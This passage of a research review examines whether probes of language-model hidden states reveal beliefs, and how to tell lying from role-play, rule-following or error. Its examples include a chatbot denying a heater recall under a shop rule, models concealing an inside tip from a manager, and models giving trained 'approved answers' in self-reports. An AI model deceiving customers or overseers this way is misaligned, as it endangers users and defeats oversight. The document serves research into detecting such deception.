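In another experiment directly relevant to thrashing, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the word's concept to the model's earlier hidden states, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model apparently checked the word against its earlier internal activity, but altering that activity could easily make the check give the wrong result.

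By that logic, the early activity of "say 48" should have made Opus 4.6 more likely to accept 48 as its own answer. It still disowned the number, perhaps because the written calculation clearly contradicted it, or because a feature that promotes a number differs from the concept of that number. If the first explanation is right, the model inferred "by accident" from its own text, and the phrase reveals little about its internal processing.

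General statements about feelings and preferences are even harder to check. Eleos AI Research, which studies the welfare of AI systems, conducted 259 interviews with two early versions of Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's summary, the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted which ones it chose. It tended to report preferring creative and complex tasks but didn't choose them over concrete and simple ones. Eleos also found that the model's behaviour and beliefs about itself closely matched the part of Anthropic's constitution that describes Claude's nature, so its answers may largely repeat what it learned in training.

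*Opus 4.7 Part 3* makes a similar criticism of a later model, arguing from Anthropic's own welfare assessment that Opus 4.7 seems to have "learned to give approved answers on self-reports". Such training would make calm answers as hard to trust as distressed ones.

The answers also vary with the conversation. Opus 4.8 put the chance that its interests matter morally at roughly 20% in two interviews and 50% in a third. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that Opus 5 gave 41%, but 15% to 35% when it had access to a draft of its system card and extensive internal documents. New information can justify a new estimate, but if the answers measured a stable inner state, they should not depend so heavily on background documents.

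Recent models often raise this problem themselves. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its reports against evidence of its internal states, and Opus 5 often noted that it can't introspect reliably. These statements may come from training too, but checking the reports is a good idea. For answer thrashing, researchers could add the "say 48" direction while a model works on a problem it has never seen, then ask it why it wrote 48. A model could report a slip just by reading its own text. Its account of the triangle problem would deserve more weight if it could also report that the number had been active since it read the question, and did so only when researchers had added the direction.

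## What a gap shows about what the model believes

Suppose a probe reads Yes just before the heater chatbot writes No. It is tempting to conclude that the chatbot believes there is a recall and denies it anyway. That conclusion takes several steps. If P stands for "there is a recall on this heater", they are roughly these:

1. A probe on the model's hidden states reads P.
2. The reading tracks what the model takes to be true, and not something that merely tends to go with truth.
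3. The model uses this internal state as one uses a belief, for instance to draw conclusions.
4. So the model believes P.
5. The model asserts not-P.
6. So the model speaks against its own belief.

Researchers can establish the internal reading and see that the model wrote "No". It is still uncertain what the reading tracks and whether the model uses it. A less obvious question is whether writing "No" amounts to asserting it.

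### Four requirements for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the reading is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This matters because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs well. The probes in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) clearly met this standard on Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUC of 1.0 on new statements about animals. On the same network with random weights, they reached only 0.50 to 0.58, so the probes had not created the distinction themselves. On long paths in the ant-on-a-grid task, by contrast, the probe did little better than guessing.

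Accuracy on a list of settled facts doesn't show which property a probe has learned to recognise, because the true statements on any such list are also easy to look up and widely accepted. A probe that recognised either of those properties instead of truth would score just as well.

Coherence means that a probe's reading for a sentence fits its readings for the sentence's negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to Azaria and Mitchell's data, and the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Bao and colleagues suspected that such failures came more from the models than from the probes. In eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in the instruction-trained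 version of Llama 3.1 70B.

"Succeeded" here means only an AUC above 0.5, which is better than chance. An AUC on negated sentences also compares them only with one another. A probe could give "Paris is in France" 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.7 and still get a perfect AUC, as long as it ranked every true negation above every false one. It would then rate both a sentence and its negation as probably true, which is incoherent.

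Uniformity means that the same method can read a model's beliefs across subjects. It matters in the heater case because nobody will have trained a truth probe on heater recalls. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements carried over to question answering and to sentences joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did noticeably worse with "or". In Llama 2 7B, true and false statements separated clearly only when they were about Spanish translations. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read them all with one probe.

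Use means that the model relies on the representation when it generates text. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, the model was using that representation. Without such evidence, the information may be available only to the researcher. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes this from the model itself knowing it.

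Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found some evidence that a model uses its truth direction. They gave Llama 2 13B a premise followed by a conclusion and shifted the premise's hidden states along that direction. Making the premise look less true lowered the truth reading for conclusions that followed from it, by up to about ten percentage points, and raised the reading for conclusions that contradicted it. They measured the effect along the same direction and not in the model's answers, so the result shows that the direction plays a role in inference but doesn't show that it affects what the model says. Many of the features that the true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B relied on hardly affected that model's output.

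In the heater case, it is unusually hard to test whether the chatbot uses any belief it has about the recall. Under the shop's rule, the chatbot answers No whether or not there is a recall, so such a belief would not change that answer. It might affect other responses, such as whether the chatbot recommends leaving the heater on overnight.

### What else the reading could track

A probe that tracks majority opinion can produce a gap where there is no conflict. Suppose a user asks whether the colour red enrages bulls, and the model correctly answers no. The probe will output yes, because most people say it does, and the model will seem to contradict itself. This is unlikely with a question about a particular heater, since most people have no opinion about it. Obscure facts supplied in the prompt are therefore better test material than famous ones.

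A probe that tracks the answer a grader wants, or the answer a character would give, has the opposite fault of hiding a gap. In the heater case, both answers are No, so the probe's output would match the stated answer.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B using yes/no science questions with no preceding conversation. They then told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two reversed answers. The probe's readings flipped, so false answers now registered as factual. The researchers suggest that the probe had learned to detect which behaviour is correct in the circumstances, which normally coincides with telling the truth.

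They next trained a probe on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that its readings would not depend on the reversal. Then they replayed a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but readings for questions about chakras flipped. The model's answers followed the same pattern. Its accuracy was still 95% on general facts, but on chakras it fell from 78% to zero.

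In another script, two copies of a language model debated whether they were conscious, and the readings shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly affected the readings. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play. Their interpretation is convincing for the debate, because a real change of mind would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. It is less clear for the chakra script, where the model might have come to accept what it had apparently been saying.

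Given these results, a reading of No in the heater case would mean very little. A reading of Yes would be harder to dismiss, since neither the shop's wishes nor playing a loyal employee would produce it. But it could still come from something superficial, such as the word "recall" appearing many times in the prompt.

Irrelevant text can greatly change a probe's reading. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premise with random characters or an unrelated statement. In Llama 2 7B, on school science questions, this moved the reading for the conclusion 0.7 to 1.2 times as much as the real premise did. The ratio was still 0.4 to 0.7 when they trained the probes on examples that included premises. So a small shift in a reading after someone adds a rule to the prompt is evidence that the model has registered the rule only if a meaningless addition of similar length shifts the reading less.

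In the later layers of another model, OLMo 7B, the version trained to follow instructions was more likely than the other version to represent statements in its prompt as true, even against its own assessment. So the exact wording of the shop's rule could matter. "This heater is not under recall" may change the reading because it makes a factual claim about the heater, which "Never admit to a recall" does not.

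### Whether the model had concluded anything before the question

Researchers often try to find out what a model believes by asking it afterwards. They risk taking its answer as proof that it had already settled on that answer, when it may have done so only in response to the question. Shkolnikov calls this risk deferred commitment.

Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B on a version of the secret-number game described at the beginning. When the prompt told the models to choose one of ten options secretly, their later answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt told them which option was their secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Asked for the underlying value instead of its number on the list, they were right in all 160 cases. Their answers to repeated questions also shifted in the first version of the game, but almost never in the second.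 The models could evidently keep a secret that was in the text, but naming a secret choice later did not show that they had made one earlier.

The heater chatbot has read the recall notice, so its situation is more like the version with a stated choice. But it may still have to infer that the customer's heater was recalled. Suppose the notice covers heaters made before March, and the customer mentioned earlier that this one was made in February. If someone later asks the chatbot whether the heater was recalled, it may combine the two facts for the first time. A correct answer would show that the chatbot could reach the conclusion, but not that it had already done so when it wrote "No".

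Shkolnikov explicitly exempts evidence from hidden states, and a probe reading taken just before the word "No" does avoid the problem. But many supposedly internal readings still have it, because they are taken after an added question such as "Did you lie?". Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that asking their test questions might have changed the states they measured.

How much this matters depends on what we mean by belief. Most people believe that Lisbon is south of Oslo, although few have thought about it. In this sense, a model could believe that there is a recall without having drawn that conclusion. But a conclusion the model hasn't drawn can't compete with another answer.

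### Whether writing "No" is an assertion

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents it as your own belief. If the heater chatbot really contradicts its own belief, it asserts the first half of such a sentence, and the second half, though unsaid, is true of it.

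In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how 12 models handle Moore's paradox. They took 200 simple facts and wrote sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", attributed them to a speaker named Robin, and asked the models whether what Robin said made sense. Nearly all the models rated these sentences as making more sense than outright contradictions but less than ordinary sentences, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference.

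The models also distinguished asserting from reciting. In one variant, Robin has to read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and add a comment, which makes "but I don't believe that" sensible. In this setting, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning text and 40 without it, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence.

To test whether the models reached their answers by reasoning about the speaker, the researchers asked them which sentences Robin might say in each of 12 situations. Most models answered that Robin would assert whatever Robin believed, even against the evidence. For example, someone who has seen good inspection results for a glass walkway but still believes it unsafe would call it unsafe. The researchers then reversed the question, giving the models a Moorean sentence and asking which situations Robin could be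 in when saying it. A model that reasoned about the speaker should accept only the situations in which it had answered that Robin might say the sentence. With reasoning text, the four model families accepted 27% to 58% of the situations they had earlier ruled out.

The reasoning texts suggest why, since more than 89% of them in two of the families mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a rule speakers must follow.

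These results all concern Robin. They show that models have learned that assertion and belief go together, but not that the models' own statements follow the same norm. Recalling a well-known paradox is poor evidence that they do. So a mismatch between a model's hidden states and its output may not be the same kind of failing as insincerity in a person.

In light of the worksheet example, a chatbot that gives the shop's answer about the heater may be closer to reading a script aloud than to asserting something. If so, it would not be speaking against its belief, though the customer can't see the script and will be misled either way.

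### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Inferring a belief from a probe assumes that beliefs are states inside the model, a view philosophers call representationalism. On this view, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), believing P requires an internal state that represents P and plays the right causal role. However, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that no theory of belief has universal support.

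The main alternative here is dispositionalism. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) defines it, believing P means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. These may be dispositions to behave in certain ways, to form other mental states or, on some versions, to have conscious experiences. On the versions that leave out experience, a model that acts as if P were true in enough situations believes P, whatever a probe reads. On these versions, if a probe reads P but this makes no difference to anything the model would write, the model doesn't believe P.

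This view handles some cases well. The model organism that assumes its user is a woman uses feminine forms when translating into French but denies knowing the user's gender. A dispositionalist can attribute the belief to the model from its translations, without examining its internals.

The definition has more trouble when the dispositions conflict. The heater chatbot tends to answer No under the rule and Yes without it, so which tendency counts depends on what "suitable" means in the definition. Disregarding the answers under the rule as distorted assumes that the rule makes the chatbot hide its belief rather than change it, which is the point in dispute.

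Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they argue that behaviour is poor evidence of belief for language models. A researcher can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering a dollar if the event they choose happens. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want one. But researchers can inspect all of its hidden states and change them at will. This is a practical argument for looking inside models, and its strength depends on how uninformative their behaviour is.

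### Whether models have degrees of confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) question whether numbers such as a probe's 0.96 or an answer probability of 0.02 measure how confident a model is. They consider it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

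One difficulty is that a model assigns probabilities to tokens, while confidence concerns propositions. Suppose someone asks whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model gives "Yes" 0.55, "Sure" 0.05, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12 and all other tokens 0.08. Its confidence that he did might be 0.55 if we count only "Yes", or 0.60 if we also count "Sure". It might also be 0.75, if we divide that 0.60 by the combined probability of "Yes", "Sure" and "No", which is 0.80. None of these figures accounts for "Probably", and it is hard to see how to combine a 12% chance of writing that word with the degree of confidence it expresses. Rewording the question would also change the probabilities.

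Asking the model for a percentage doesn't solve the problem, because random sampling partly determines the number it gives. Repeating the question many times helps, but the spread of answers depends on sampling settings that the user chooses. Keeling and Street object to probes too, because a probe could also predict truth if the model had *desires* whose strength happened to correlate with it. And even a state that does resemble belief need not come in degrees.

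If they are right, the gap of 0.94 in the opening example is the difference between a classifier's estimate and the probability of a word, not between two degrees of confidence. The estimate and the probability may have no common scale.

The best reply so far comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They don't equate a model's belief with any one response. Instead, they ask whether a single hidden number can predict many different responses. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a probability, ratings and various decisions. If *z* is the model's supposed degree of belief, between 0 and 1, the probability that it takes a given action is

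logit(probability of acting) = a + b·logit(z)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), and *a* and *b* are constants for each type of decision, with *b* positive so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely.

Some of the decisions differed only in their wording. For example, a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one point otherwise is worth taking whenever the event is more than one-third likely. In other versions, the instructions set a threshold of one-third directly, or penalized missing the event twice as heavily as a false alarm. A model that believes the event is 40% likely should act in all three versions.

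For the most capable models, the researchers could infer *z* from some of the responses and use it to rank the remaining responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The predictions remained accurate for unfamiliar wordings and subject areas. Weaker models were much less predictable and often acted differently when the same decision was presented as a bet. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90% of the predictive power, so Keeling and Street's doubts about self-reported confidence seem to matter less in practice than one might expect.

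This largely answers the objections about wording and random sampling, since the method allows for noise in every response. It also weakens the claim that a model's behaviour reveals too little about its beliefs. It does not show that *z* corresponds to a real state that causes the responses, which is what Keeling and Street mean by confidence. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, though a dispositionalist would probably need little more evidence to accept that they do.

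None of these models had a reason to answer falsely, but the method would suit a model that does. Researchers could infer *z* from what the heater chatbot recommends, such as unplugging the heater or ordering a replacement part, and then check whether its direct answer about the recall fits. If every other response pointed to a high *z* and only that answer did not, they would have found a gap without using a probe. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number, which brought no detectable improvement. In a model that kept separate private and public answers, a second number could explain the difference between them.

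Researchers tested whether a belief belongs to a model or to a single conversation. They had two models start reasoning about the same case several times and sampled several probability estimates after each start. About half the variation in the estimates came from differences in the opening reasoning. A model's answer in a neutral conversation is therefore an imperfect guide to what it believes in another, even when nobody has told it to lie.

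### Telling the explanations apart

If the heater chatbot writes No, it may be lying, playing a role, following a rule, making an error, or reporting a changed mind. Lying here means stating something one believes to be false in order to mislead the listener. Suppose the recall notice comes before the shop's rule in the prompt, so that researchers can take one reading between them and another just before the answer. The explanations then lead to different expectations:

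| Explanation | Reading before the rule | Reading before the answer | What should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes | Yes | Learning that the customer already knows |
| Role-play | Yes | Yes, or No if it follows the character | An invitation to drop the role |
| Rule-following | Yes | Yes | Removing the rule |
| Error | No or unclear | No or unclear | Clearer evidence |
| Change of mind | Yes | No | Removing whatever persuaded the model |

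More than one explanation can be true of the same answer. For example, a chatbot may lie because a rule requires it. At best, the two readings can separate error and a change of mind from the other explanations. Researchers also need to check the logit margin before treating a false answer as an error of judgment. In one of Shkolnikov's tests, about a fifth of sampled answers were false under every sampling setting that allowed false answers, and the model had ranked some of those false answers below another answer.

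Varying what the listener knows can separate lying from plain rule-following. Shkolnikov tested the same two models in the trading-bot scenario, varying whether the manager, Amy, already knew about the inside tip. When she did not know, concealment was 33 percentage points more likely for Gemma and 13 points more likely for Qwen. A model that only followed a fixed rule should not respond to what Amy knows. But the effect depended heavily on phrasing, shrinking to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were worded negatively.

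Telling the models how to conceal the tip also had a large effect, raising concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen compared with giving them only a motive. Much of what looks like lying in such scenarios may therefore be the models following instructions.

The same test would need care with the heater, because a customer who mentions having read the recall notice both reveals what they know and gives the chatbot another reason to think there is a recall. If the chatbot then stops denying the recall, it may have corrected an error rather than abandoned a lie. In the trading test, the tip was already in the prompt, so Amy's knowledge of it added no evidence.

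If a model is role-playing, it should stop when told it can. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini fictional scenarios, like the one about the secret service agent, then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself. It nearly always identified itself as Gemini again. When asked, several models also judged most of these scenarios much less plausible than prompts from real users. But both questions draw attention to the fiction, so the answers can't show that the model was treating the scenario as fiction when it gave its original answer. In the heater case, the chatbot might also take an invitation to drop the role as permission to ignore the shop's rule. If so, the test would not distinguish role-play from rule-following.

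A change of mind is hardest to distinguish from role-play, because the internal reading can change with the character the model is playing. One way to tell them apart is to add a second speaker to the same conversation, such as a safety inspector, and have the model write both speakers' lines. If the reading returns to Yes for the inspector and to No for the shop assistant, as it did in the argument about consciousness, the model is probably playing parts. If the model had really come to think there was no recall, the reading should stay at No for both, and the model should also treat the heater as safe when it answers questions that don't mention a recall.
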